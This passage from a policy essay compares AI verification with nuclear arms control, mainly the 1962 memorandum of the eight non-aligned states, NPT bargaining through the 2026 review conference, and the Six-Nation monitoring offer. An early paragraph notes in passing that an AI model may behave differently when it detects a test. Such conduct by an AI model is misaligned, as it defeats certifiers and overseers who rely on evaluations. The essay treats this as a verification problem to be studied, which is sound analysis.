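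If the United States cannot verify a Chinese model, Singapore could do so only if it had better access, because the technical difficulty is the same for both. China might show a third country's inspectors what it would never show American ones, provided that they reported only whether it had kept the agreement. This would be a practical use of the confidentiality in Hörner's model. Fey and Ramsay also leave room for this kind of mediation, because their theorem is about mediators who pass on what the parties say, and they note that an institution can still be useful by monitoring behaviour that others cannot observe.

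Tran's analogy with medicine is weaker than it looks. An AI model may act differently when it detects a test, whereas a drug does not respond to being watched. A government that wanted to cheat could also submit one model for certification and use another, while a drug company that wants approval has to run trials under the regulator's rules. A certificate is therefore only as reliable as the certifier's access to the models in use. Two of the three strategies that Tran finds in these countries (delay with hedging, and selective alignment) serve the country that uses them rather than the two rivals. Only the third, which Tran calls normative intermediation, is mediation in the ordinary sense.

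A third state would need much more consent to verify an AI agreement than to detect a nuclear test. Before Washington and Beijing agree on anything, it can gather evidence about chips, buildings and published models, which may be enough to correct some exaggerated fears. It could gather evidence about training only after the two powers let inspectors in.

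## The nuclear test ban and the eight non-aligned states, 1954 to 1963

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It was more than twice as powerful as its designers expected, and the fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A month later India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on test explosions in a statement to the House of the People, the lower house of parliament. Its *Parliamentary Debates* (1954) give the statement in full. Nehru said the powers could stop testing without waiting for general disarmament, and argue about production and stockpiles later. Meanwhile he wanted them and the UN to publish what they knew about the weapons' effects, because he expected informed public opinion to do the most to bring about a halt.

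India sent the proposal to the UN's Disarmament Commission within a week. In its covering letter, reproduced in the United Nations' *Fourth Report of the Disarmament Commission* (1954), India conceded that only "the Powers principally concerned" could settle the matter. That month the Soviet Union tried to seat India, China and Czechoslovakia on the sub-committee that would hold private talks, and lost the vote by ten to one. The commission attached India's letter to its report in July and did nothing more with it.

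President Eisenhower wrote to Nehru in December 1957 that the United States could not stop testing as an isolated step and also wanted an end to the production of nuclear weapons. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), the standard history of the talks, describes how this position gave way in 1958 under pressure from Senate hearings, scientists and Soviet offers. From late 1958 until September 1961, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union observed an informal halt, which was roughly what Nehru had asked for. In the months before the 1958 talks, American officials had judged their letters to Moscow mainly by the likely effect on public opinion. Nehru's appeal may have helped shape that opinion, though nobody can say how much.

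Votes at the UN had less effect. In 1959 India and 23 other states got the General Assembly to ask for the halt in testing to continue, by 60 votes to 1 with 20 abstentions. The Assembly also voted 51 to 16 to ask France not to test in the Sahara, but France exploded its first bomb there three months later.

### From ten nations to eighteen

In 1959 the four main powers set up a Ten Nation Committee on disarmament, with five members from NATO, five from the Warsaw Pact and none from outside the two alliances. The Soviet Union had been demanding equal numbers for the two sides since 1957. The committee began meeting in Geneva in March 1960. In May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and a summit in Paris collapsed, and in late June the Soviet delegation walked out, ending the talks.

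The Soviet Union had suggested adding five non-aligned states and was promoting a "troika" principle, under which Western, communist and neutral states would share control of international bodies. The General Assembly gained seventeen members in 1960 alone, most of them African. *The Neutralist World and Disarmament Negotiations* (Nogee, 1965) attributes the eventual enlargement to the neutrals' growing influence and their strong wish to curb the arms race. Washington and Moscow agreed on eight new members, and the Assembly endorsed the list in December 1961: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt).

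The eight states were a mixed group. Brazil and Mexico belonged to a defence treaty with the United States, and Sweden was a rich European neutral. Only Burma, Ethiopia, India and the United Arab Republic had been full participants at the Belgrade conference that founded the Non-Aligned Movement. The neutrals had also lost some standing in the West at that conference, because the Soviet Union ended the moratorium on nuclear tests the day it opened and the leaders there responded mildly. Even *Belgrade*, by the National Committee for Sane Nuclear Policy, an American group that campaigned against testing, complained of a "curious and dismaying double standard".

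The new Eighteen Nation Committee opened in Geneva on 14 March 1962 with seventeen delegations, because France refused to take its seat. Its rules and main papers are in the United Nations' *Communication Dated 31 May 1962 from the Co-Chairmen of the Conference* (1962). The chair passed to a different country each day, but the United States and the Soviet Union were permanent co-chairs. Within a week the committee handed the test ban to a sub-committee of the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. The eight non-aligned states could discuss the subject in the full committee, but they were not on the sub-committee where the three nuclear powers negotiated.

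### The joint memorandum of April 1962

By April the three were stuck on verification, because seismograph readings did not always show whether a tremor under Soviet territory was an earthquake or a bomb. On 9 April the American and British governments told Moscow that a treaty needed international verification inside the Soviet Union, and that without it American tests would go ahead later that month, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exchange. The Soviet Union maintained that national instruments were good enough and that foreign inspectors would be spies.

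On 16 April the eight put forward a joint memorandum. It was short, and its authors offered it as a set of ideas. The system they outlined had four steps:

1. Observation posts keep a continuous watch for explosions. Most would belong to existing national networks, and the parties could agree to add new posts or better instruments.
2. An international commission processes all the data and reports on any explosion or suspicious event. Its members would be a few highly qualified scientists, "possibly from non-aligned countries".
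3. If the commission can't identify an event, it tells the government concerned which points need clearing up. The two then consult on further measures, which may include "verification in loco", meaning a visit to the site.
4. The commission sends its assessment to all the parties, and each decides for itself what to do about the treaty.

The third step was ambiguous. Every party would accept an "obligation" to give the commission the facts it needed, and under this obligation a party "could invite" the commission to visit. A Soviet reader could conclude that no scientist would enter the country uninvited, while an American could argue that a government obliged to supply the facts would have to issue the invitation if nothing else would settle the question.

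The eight did not spell out what would happen if a government refused to let the scientists in. But the commission would then report that it had been unable to identify the event, and the other parties could leave the treaty. A government with nothing to hide would therefore usually do better to admit the scientists. But an innocent government might also refuse, to protect a missile base near the epicentre, and the others could not distinguish this from cheating.

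### Two readings of one text

Moscow replied in three days, calling the memorandum a constructive contribution. It was willing to study the memorandum as a basis for negotiation, on the understanding that each state would decide for itself whether to invite the commission. According to the United Nations record, the Soviet delegate told the sub-committee that the eight had proposed national posts instead of an international network. This went further than the memorandum, which allowed for new posts chosen by agreement. The Soviet government also read the memorandum as requiring a halt to testing during the talks, which suited Moscow because the American tests were days away.

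Britain and the United States accepted the text as "one of the bases" for negotiation. Another United Nations record shows that Joseph Godber, the British delegate, read it as providing for both an international detection system and an international commission. The sponsors did not settle the argument over its meaning. By the British account, they admitted that parts of it were vague and asked the powers to negotiate over it rather than interpret it.

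Vague wording can help when two governments want a deal and need a way to present it at home. But the memorandum was vague on the point in dispute, so each side could accept it without conceding anything.

A declassified cable shows that the Americans did this deliberately. The State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*, sent from Geneva to Washington in mid-May, reported that for four weeks all the US delegation's test ban statements had addressed the memorandum. The delegation had been careful not to abandon any part of the American position, and had presented its questions as "mere tentative explorations". It wanted to give the impression that the United States was seriously exploring the plan. It had also deterred the sponsors from explaining what they had meant by turning the debate into a quarrel over whose interpretation was right.

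The delegation recognised that the tactic would work only while the Soviet side stayed rigid. If Moscow produced a draft treaty based on the memorandum, the United States would be in a "difficult position". Moscow produced no such draft and kept refusing to discuss anything else until Washington accepted inspection by invitation.

### How many inspections

In August 1962 Britain and the United States offered a choice of two treaties. One would ban all tests, require on-site inspections, and create an International Scientific Commission similar to the one proposed in the memorandum. The other would ban tests everywhere except underground, with no inspections. The Soviet Union rejected both.

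The argument then narrowed to the number of inspections allowed each year. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that the Soviet Union might accept two or three. Jacobson and Stein trace this figure to July 1959, when a Soviet deputy premier mentioned it to the governor of Michigan. Moscow had formally proposed three inspections in 1960, then withdrawn the offer. The United States, which had once wanted twenty, now asked for eight to ten and soon came down to seven. Talks resumed in January 1963 but soon stalled, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

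Mediators had to close a gap between three and seven inspections a year, which affected the chance of catching a secret test. Suppose that seismographs record 70 unidentified tremors in the Soviet Union in a year and that five of them are secret tests. If inspectors pick sites at random, three visits have a 20% chance of reaching at least one test and seven visits have a 42% chance. Real inspectors would choose the most suspicious sites and do better. But reaching the right site might not be enough, because a 1959 study for the American government found that inspectors would have a fairly small chance of recovering radioactive debris from an underground explosion.

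Whether 20% is enough depends on how much a government would fear being caught. Many of the American scientists at the technical talks of 1959 concluded that the number of inspections was essentially a political question, as the Soviet side had always said. That should have left room for the eight to propose a figure in between. But each leader had to defend the number at home. Kennedy needed the votes of two thirds of the Senate, and Khrushchev had to justify letting in any foreign inspectors at all.

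Most neutrals had stopped believing that inspections were essential, according to a Washington Post report quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*. Swedish instruments had given them some evidence for this by detecting an American underground explosion in New Mexico in December 1961. Kydd's argument about peacemakers may explain why this did not persuade Washington. A government that wanted a test ban above all had reason to say cheating would be easy to detect, whether or not it was.

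### A treaty that left out underground tests

On 2 July 1963, in East Berlin, Khrushchev publicly offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Talks with Averell Harriman of the United States and Lord Hailsham of Britain opened in Moscow on 15 July, and at the first meeting Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections. The envoys saw no use in arguing and said their governments would settle for a ban in the three environments as a first step, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting. The State Department's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* records that Khrushchev called the whole question of inspection outdated and would not agree "even to one single inspection".

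The inspection dispute had concerned only underground tests, and it disappeared because the Partial Test Ban Treaty allows these unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country conducting them. Each power could detect explosions in the air or the sea from outside the other's territory, so the treaty has no inspectors, observation posts or commission.

| | Underground tests | Detection | Visits to suspicious sites |
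|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet draft, November 1961 | Halted until the powers agree on controls | National systems | None |
| Western position, April 1962 | Banned | International system | Required |
| Memorandum of the eight, April 1962 | Banned | Mainly national posts, reporting to a commission of scientists | By invitation or after consultation |
| Moscow treaty, July 1963 | Allowed if the debris stays within the country | Left to each party | None |

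The envoys initialled the treaty on 25 July, ten days after talks began, and the foreign ministers signed it on 5 August. None of the eight took part. Even Britain had little say, because Hailsham had instructions to accept whatever the Americans and Soviets agreed on, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom*.

### The eight, the Cuban crisis and direct talks

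It is unclear whether the eight made this treaty more likely, because most of its terms predated their memorandum. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests without new international machinery in September 1961. The Soviet draft of that November covered the same three environments as the final treaty and relied on national detection, but it also included a halt to underground tests. The second Western draft of August 1962 left out an underground halt, and the remaining obstacle was removed in July 1963, when Khrushchev stopped insisting on one.

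The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a strong reason to want some agreement. Khrushchev sent his letter on inspections within two months. But the talks then stalled for half a year, and he ended up offering fewer inspections than he had earlier. If the crisis mattered, it was presumably because it made him want a treaty enough to accept a partial one.

The Soviet quarrel with China is another possible cause of the treaty. Jacobson and Stein report the Chinese charge that in June 1959 Moscow tore up an agreement to help China build a bomb, and suggest that a test ban may have become more attractive to Moscow from then on. The quarrel was public by July 1963, and the National Security Archive (2003) adds that the treaty deepened it. Public fear of fallout also favoured a ban on the tests that produced it. Since all these causes favoured a ban, the record does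 not allow anyone to separate their effects with confidence.

The case for direct talks is stronger because it rests on what officials did. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21* (1963), written weeks after the treaty, dates serious attention to a partial ban from Khrushchev's offer in East Berlin. Khrushchev also told Harriman that Kennedy's conciliatory speech of 10 June was the best by any president since Roosevelt. He said this the day after a successful negotiation, so it should carry somewhat less weight, but no comparable evidence connects his decision to the non-aligned states' memorandum.

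Nogee credits the eight with a more modest achievement than that, saying their presence reduced the polemics and made the nuclear powers, especially the Soviets, use more reasonable arguments. The eight did not substantially affect the outcome, and the powers negotiated both the test ban and the 1963 "hot line" between Washington and Moscow "without an audience".

This judgment is probably right about the treaty, though it may be a little harsh on the eight states. The American delegation in Geneva advised that any new proposal should be at least superficially related to their memorandum, and the Western draft of August 1962 included a scientific commission. In November 1962 the General Assembly recommended that, if the powers could not agree on a full ban by the new year, they should ban tests in three environments and suspend underground tests on the basis of the memorandum. The eight had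 thus helped to make a partial ban respectable, but the powers accepted only the ban in three environments, which restricted them less than suspending underground tests would have.

The three powers would very likely have signed much the same treaty without the eight. The memorandum could have made more difference to a complete ban, which is what the eight wrote it for. If Moscow had turned it into a draft treaty in the spring of 1962, Washington would have had to accept a plan by neutral governments or reject it in front of them. Instead, both powers kept testing underground for almost three decades. The committee moved on to the spread of nuclear weapons, and it was the 1980s before another group of states, most of them from outside the blocs, offered to monitor the tests themselves.

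## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the bargaining power of consent

Three nuclear powers could agree on a partial test ban among themselves, but a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons would work only if the countries without them joined. France had tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and many experts expected others to follow. The US government feared that a nuclear-armed ally might drag it into a war it could not control, and the Soviet government faced the prospect of several nuclear neighbours. The two governments therefore wanted much the same treaty. They needed a mediator less than they had in 1962, but they needed other governments' consent, and developing countries could ask for something in return.

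### Five principles in 1965

The two powers began with rival drafts, which Shaker (1980) reprints in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. The American draft of August 1965 barred the transfer of nuclear weapons into another state's "national control", which left some room for a jointly run NATO force. The Soviet draft also barred transfers to groups of states and to military units under an alliance's command.

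In November the eight non-aligned members of the Eighteen Nation Committee offered the General Assembly a compromise. The Assembly adopted it on 19 November 1965 as Resolution 2028. The UN General Assembly text gives five principles for a treaty:

1. It should have no loopholes that let any state spread nuclear weapons, directly or indirectly.
2. It should contain "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear states.
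3. It should be a step towards general disarmament and, more particularly, nuclear disarmament.
4. It should have workable provisions to make it effective.
5. It should not affect the right of any group of states to keep nuclear weapons out of their region by treaty.

The delegate of Cyprus said that the principles drew on American, Soviet and non-aligned sources. The second principle reflected the wishes of non-nuclear states, and Latin American countries had asked for the fifth. Pakistan's delegate asked whether the principles were a moral exhortation or prerequisites for a treaty, according to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1372nd Meeting* (1965). Judging by the negotiations that followed, the two powers treated the ban on loopholes as a prerequisite but bargained over the balance of obligations.

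### From the drafts of August 1967 to the final text

PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025) concludes that Washington and Moscow alone settled Articles I and II, the core of the treaty. Article I forbids nuclear states from handing over nuclear weapons or helping others make them, and Article II forbids all other states from receiving or making them. On 24 August 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts of the treaty, leaving only the article on inspection blank.

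These drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, which states a treaty's aims but imposes no duties. The US State Department's *Aide Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967) pointed out that the eight had themselves suggested a "declaration of intention" a year earlier. On 19 September Mexico's delegate, Jorge Castañeda, went further and proposed separate articles on disarmament, regional zones and peaceful nuclear explosions, and a stronger article on nuclear energy.

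*The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018) includes American documents that show why the powers listened. In April 1967 the State Department's head of policy planning warned that non-nuclear states feared "being frozen indefinitely into second class status". On 16 September Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, was still unwilling to make disarmament a legal requirement. By January 1968 both powers had accepted a disarmament article, mainly to win support for the treaty. This change within four months is the best evidence in this case that needing other states' consent could change a superpower's position.

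| Subject | Drafts of August 1967 | Final text, June 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear disarmament | An aim in the preamble | A duty to negotiate (Article VI) |
| Peaceful nuclear energy | A right to develop it and to exchange information | Also a promise to facilitate exchanges of equipment and materials (Article IV) |
| Peaceful explosions | An aim in the preamble | A duty to share the benefits (Article V) |
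| Regional zones | A note in the preamble | A protected right (Article VII) |
| Reviews | One, after five years | Further reviews every five years if a majority asks |
| Duration | Unlimited | A majority decides after 25 years |
| Security guarantees | None | None |

The powers accepted Mexico's proposal but weakened its wording. Castañeda's disarmament article would have committed only the nuclear states to negotiate "with all speed and perseverance", and it listed what they should agree on, starting with a ban on all nuclear tests. Article VI applies to every party and requires only "negotiations in good faith on effective measures" to end the arms race and achieve nuclear disarmament. The January draft did not specify nuclear disarmament. Sweden got the word "nuclear" added in March, when "at an early date" was also added.

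Something similar happened with nuclear energy. In a speech published by the National Security Archive, Castañeda argued that countries permanently renouncing certain experiments had an "authentic right" to the scientific benefits. He wanted the nuclear states to have a duty to share technology. Both powers rejected the word "duty" but accepted a Nigerian proposal that they "facilitate" exchanges. This change came in the final weeks, after the draft had reached the General Assembly. Washington tried to prevent further Mexican amendments there and partly failed, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*. The treaty's sponsors wanted a large majority in the Assembly, which gave developing countries some bargaining power.

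These gains can be overstated. *Selected key documents from UK state papers* notes that British negotiators gave little attention to disarmament and peaceful uses compared with NATO's arrangements and inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union were already discussing a full test ban and an end to the production of bomb material, so a promise to negotiate required little more of them. The article on peaceful explosions proved nearly worthless because the United States regarded any such device as a bomb.

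America's rich allies also had more influence than the non-aligned states. Italy and West Germany, which did not want to give up the bomb permanently, obtained the vote after 25 years. They and Japan pressed for regular reviews. President Johnson joked that the Germans "had practically written the Treaty". The vote and the reviews, which developing countries owed largely to these allies, later became their main sources of leverage.

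### What the powers refused, and why India stayed out

The powers set no date for disarmament, accepted no inspection of their own nuclear plants under the treaty, and kept security guarantees out of it. The non-aligned states had asked the powers to promise not to attack them with nuclear weapons, and to help them if anyone else did. The first promise conflicted with NATO's plans, which allowed for using nuclear weapons first in a European war, possibly on the territory of Moscow's non-nuclear allies. The second would have been an open-ended commitment to defend countries outside the alliances. In June 1968 the Security Council adopted Resolution 255, which said that its nuclear members would have to act under the UN Charter if a nuclear state attacked a non-nuclear one with nuclear weapons. Several governments thought that this added nothing to the Charter.

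The Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. India and Brazil, two of the eight states that had written the 1965 principles, abstained.

India had fought a border war with China in 1962, two years before the first Chinese nuclear test. The treaty recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a device before 1 January 1967, so China could keep its bombs while India, if it signed, could never build any. In return India would have received a promise of negotiations on disarmament, but no firm guarantee of protection against China. It refused to sign and exploded a device of its own in 1974. The nuclear suppliers responded by tightening their export controls, which many non-aligned governments saw as a breach of their right to peaceful nuclear technology. Pakistan raised the same complaint about AI in 2026, when it warned that pacing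 could become gatekeeping.

Argentina, Brazil, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa were also still outside the treaty when Shaker wrote in 1980. Most of the developing countries that might have built a bomb had thus withheld their consent. The powers needed consent most from these countries because they could otherwise do what the treaty forbade. Few developing countries could build a frontier AI model, so Washington and Beijing would worry much less if most of them refused to join an AI treaty.

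### South Africa and the extension of 1995

The vote that Italy and West Germany had won was due in the spring of 1995. The parties could extend the treaty indefinitely, for one fixed period, or for a series of periods. The approaching vote seems to have helped the non-nuclear states. Six days before the conference opened in New York, the Security Council welcomed new security assurances from all five nuclear states, which now included promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear parties. The assurances were still political statements, and four of the five states attached exceptions.

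The nuclear states and their allies wanted an indefinite, unconditional extension of the treaty. Indonesia and about a dozen other countries preferred renewable periods of 25 years, so that the nuclear states would have to account for their conduct at each renewal. The Non-Aligned Movement met in Bandung during the conference but could not agree on a common position.

South Africa had unusual standing with both sides. It had built six nuclear bombs under apartheid and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991. Its foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, told the conference that South Africa supported an unlimited extension but wanted two other decisions alongside it: a stronger review process, and a set of principles on disarmament and non-proliferation to serve as a yardstick in later reviews.

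The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, worked with a small group of delegations to combine these ideas into a package. Its principles called for a complete test ban by 1996, immediate talks on ending the production of bomb material, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear weapons. Preparatory meetings would take place in each of the three years before a review conference. Arab states would not accept a permanent treaty while Israel remained outside it, so the United States, Russia and Britain sponsored a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. On 11 May 1995 the conference adopted the whole package without a vote.

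The compromise worked because South Africa kept the principles separate from the extension. The nuclear states got a permanent treaty that would not lapse if they failed to disarm, while the non-aligned states got a programme with one firm date and more occasions to ask about progress. In Kydd's models, a mediator can lean towards each side on a different issue. South Africa came close to this, agreeing with Washington about the treaty's duration and with the non-aligned states about disarmament.

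### Did the extension give away leverage?

Critics accused South Africa of helping to give away the only thing the non-nuclear states could withhold. Later events partly supported them. China tested a bomb within days of the decision, and France resumed testing in the Pacific in September. Negotiators finished the complete test ban treaty on time in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never come into force. Talks on bomb material did not begin.

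Yet South Africa probably could not have preserved the leverage. The treaty had 178 parties, so 90 votes could decide its future, and more than a hundred countries had sponsored a Canadian resolution for unlimited extension. The dissenters could still deny the nuclear states a unanimous result. A permanent treaty would have been weaker if dozens of countries had voted against it, and South Africa's package got the dissenters something in return for their acquiescence.

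It is also unclear how credible the threat would have been. Suppose a non-nuclear government values the treaty at 10, mostly because it stops the neighbours from arming. It would value the treaty at 13 if the nuclear states also disarmed, and having no treaty at 4. It can threaten to let the treaty lapse unless they disarm. But the nuclear states can work out that if they ignore the threat, the government will have to choose between 10 and 4, and will vote to renew.

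The critics' case is stronger if the vote is seen as a deadline. The non-nuclear states gave up a chance to press the nuclear states for concessions every 25 years, which even a government that would never end the treaty could have used. The assurances of April 1995 suggest that such pressure worked.

### The New Agenda Coalition and the thirteen steps

In June 1998, weeks after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, eight governments from different blocs called for faster disarmament and named themselves the New Agenda Coalition. Slovenia soon left. The remaining seven were Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa and Sweden. Four of them had been among the eight non-aligned states of 1962.

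At the 2000 review conference, the coalition negotiated over disarmament directly with the five nuclear states. Unlike in 1962, a group mostly from outside the alliances was itself one of the two negotiating parties. The nuclear states had reason to make concessions, because the US Senate's vote against the test ban had embarrassed Washington and none of the five wanted the first review since the treaty's permanent extension to fail.

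The result was a list of thirteen practical steps. Britain had earlier described nuclear disarmament as its "ultimate goal", according to the Acronym Institute. All five states now gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, although they set no date. On the last day a dispute between the United States and Iraq over Iraq's compliance nearly wrecked the conference, which ran a day late while the two countries agreed on wording.

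| Some of the steps agreed in 2000 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Bring the test ban treaty into force early | Not done |
| Hold no test explosions in the meantime | None of the five announced one in the next 25 years |
| Conclude a treaty on bomb material within five years | Talks never got under way |
| Preserve the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Complete a third treaty cutting long-range weapons (START III) | Never concluded |
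| Eliminate all arsenals | All five states still have nuclear weapons |

The *2017 NPT Briefing Book* (2017), from the advocacy group PeaceWomen, called implementation of the thirteen steps "woefully inadequate". After another review failed in 2005, the parties agreed on a new action plan in 2010. According to the same book, only 5 of the plan's 22 disarmament actions had seen substantial progress.

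Both judgments come from campaigners for disarmament, and they leave out the deep cuts that Washington and Moscow made. By 2018 the two had reduced their arsenals by about 85% from Cold War levels, as Burr notes. But they did so mostly through bilateral treaties and unilateral decisions that began around the end of the Cold War, before the coalition existed, and it is hard to attribute any of the cuts to the thirteen steps. Many non-nuclear states were disappointed with this record, so in 2017 they negotiated a separate treaty, without the nuclear states, to ban nuclear weapons.

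### The 2026 review conference

The 2015 and 2022 reviews also ended without an agreed document. In 2015 the United States objected to a plan for a conference on the Middle East zone, which had been part of the deal for the 1995 extension. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

Do Hung Viet, Vietnam's ambassador to the UN, presided over the next review conference, which met in New York for four weeks in the spring of 2026. It too failed on 22 May, when Viet announced that there was no consensus on the eight-page final draft. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes a dispute over one sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats at the conference said the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected the sentence and also objected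 that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its internationally inspected nuclear sites.

Viet never put the text to the conference, and said this was partly to maintain "my neutrality". That protected the president's standing with both sides, but it also spared Washington and Tehran from having to block the document openly. Under a consensus rule, one objection is enough to stop a decision, and embarrassment is almost the only penalty for objecting. Viet called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime".

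Accounts of the cause differ. In an interview with Kommersant (Chernenko, 2026, *Уже в течение первых недель выявились острые, а порой неразрешимые противоречия*), Russia's chief delegate, Andrei Belousov, pointed to the actions of Israel and the United States. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022, and argues that reviews should not focus on such issues even if they cannot ignore them. Egypt would find that advice hard to accept, given the 1995 resolution on the Middle East. Iran was probably not the only obstacle. Viet mentioned difficulties with more than one section, and six months later Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

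The conference also showed how hard it is for the non-aligned states to mediate as a group when one of them is a party to the dispute. They had nominated Iran as one of the conference's 35 vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial post, and the United States objected at length on the first day.

### What consent bought

The non-nuclear states used their consent to win better texts, but they gained little power to enforce them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check the nuclear material of non-nuclear parties, and the agency can report a violation to the Security Council, where each of the treaty's five nuclear states has a veto. No inspector checks whether those five are negotiating in good faith on disarmament, as Article VI requires. The other parties cannot strengthen that article over their objections, because any amendment needs the approval of all five.

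Courts have not enforced the treaty's disarmament duty. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that Article VI obliges states to hold disarmament negotiations and bring them to a conclusion, a stronger reading than the nuclear states prefer. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, later sued Britain over this duty. In 2016 the court dismissed the case on a procedural point without deciding whether Britain had broken the treaty.

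Regional nuclear-weapon-free zones have been the most useful gain, because countries could create them without waiting for the nuclear states to disarm. Latin American governments signed their treaty in 1967, before Article VII existed, and countries in the South Pacific, Southeast Asia and Africa followed. By the end of 1979, all five nuclear states had signed a protocol promising not to use nuclear weapons against members of the Latin American zone. This gave Mexico and its neighbours a binding guarantee that the powers had refused to put in the global treaty.

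## The Six-Nation Initiative and its offer to monitor nuclear tests, 1984 to 1989

On 22 May 1984 the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania called on the five nuclear powers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and then to reduce their arsenals. Talks between Washington and Moscow had almost ceased, and the six leaders warned of "a rush towards global suicide". Governments had made similar appeals since Nehru's in 1954. In 1985 and 1986 the six went further and offered to monitor a halt in testing by placing their own experts at the test sites.

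### Legislators as organisers

The idea came from Parliamentarians for World Order, a network of more than 600 legislators in 33 countries. From mid-1983 its officers travelled secretly between capitals with draft texts for what they first called the Middle Power Initiative, according to *'At last, our voice is heard in the world'* (Karamouzi, 2019), a history based on Greek, British, French and American archives. They wanted Greece to join because it belonged to NATO and its prime minister, Andreas Papandreou, had a working relationship with Moscow. Argentina, India and Sweden had the technology to build a nuclear bomb, so the nuclear powers could not dismiss the group as powerless.

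Western officials also thought it hypocritical of Argentina, India and Tanzania to lecture others on disarmament when they had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Papandreou had domestic motives too. He had promised voters that he would take Greece out of NATO and remove the American bases, and had done neither. Peace diplomacy let him show independence at little risk, and Karamouzi judges that he preferred being known as a troublemaker to being ignored.

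The Soviet newspaper Pravda praised the appeal, which resembled Moscow's proposal for a nuclear freeze. Margaret Thatcher said balanced reductions were more urgent than freezes or bans that nobody could be sure of verifying. French officials doubted that the six had the means to verify a halt in testing.

After Indira Gandhi's assassination, her son and successor Rajiv Gandhi hosted the six in New Delhi in January 1985. Their Delhi Declaration called for an immediate end to nuclear tests as a step towards a treaty banning them, a halt to the production and deployment of nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them, and a ban on weapons in space. Nine months later, in October, the six asked Reagan and Gorbachev to stop testing for twelve months and offered to help with third-party verification, as the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985) reported. The letter, by Alfonsín,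 de la Madrid and colleagues (1986), proposed to set up the checks on the two powers' own territory.

### A halt on one side only

By then the Soviet Union had already stopped testing, under a moratorium that Gorbachev began on 6 August 1985, forty years after Hiroshima. He said it would expire at the end of the year unless the United States joined. In November he replied to the six in a letter that the United Nations circulated. He wrote that other means of verification could be found, including those the six had mentioned, but that each side would have to move towards the other and neither should expect a one-sided gain.

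The United States refused to join, citing the difficulty of monitoring and its plans to update its weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Opens Drive on Arms Control*. Officials also suggested that the Soviets had just finished a series of tests and could easily pause, and that they might be cheating with small explosions in Kazakhstan, according to Von Hippel and Kurokawa (2019) in *Citizen Scientist*. Frank von Hippel, an American physicist who campaigned for a test ban, took part in many of the events that follow.

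The six nations' offer of better monitoring might have answered the suspicion of cheating, but it could not remove the wish to develop new weapons. Time reported that Reagan was not eager for a total ban even if the two sides could work out how to verify it, and that the Pentagon would fiercely oppose one. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a ban misrepresented the uncertainties of seismic monitoring to keep testing going. Christopher Paine was working in Congress for a ban at the time, so this is a campaigner's view, though Time's report gives it some support.

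Soviet motives were mixed as well. Gorbachev argued publicly that nobody could upgrade nuclear weapons without testing them, but he also valued the moratorium for its political gains. According to the Gorbachev Foundation's record of a closed meeting on 24 March 1986, he regretted that the Americans were forcing him to end it, and added that it had brought a big political gain and exposed the West's lack of any intention to disarm. He nevertheless extended it again, and in August announced that it would run until 1 January 1987. Soviet testing resumed in February 1987.

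### The plan from Ixtapa

The six met at Ixtapa in Mexico in August 1986 and published a technical plan, which is in the United Nations' *Lettre datée du 14 août 1986, adressée au Secrétaire général* (1986). They would help to monitor a halt that both powers observed, for a first year, in four ways:

- At each of the three test sites then in use (Nevada in the United States, and Semipalatinsk and Novaya Zemlya in the Soviet Union), five to eight portable seismic stations, linked together, would listen for explosions of a few kilotons or even a few tons. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons.
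- Away from the test sites, observers from the six would work at 20 to 30 existing stations in each country. They would make sure that the staff used the instruments properly and reported all the data.
- Inspectors would visit the test sites after shallow earthquakes that someone might mistake for a bomb.
- Inspectors would also attend large chemical explosions, such as those used in mining.

The United States, the Soviet Union and the six countries would all have the data, and the plan suggested that they analyse it together. Letters to Reagan and Gorbachev proposed a meeting of experts to discuss the details. Rajiv Gandhi said that the group's "geographical reach, technological competence and independence of bloc rivalries should command acceptance".

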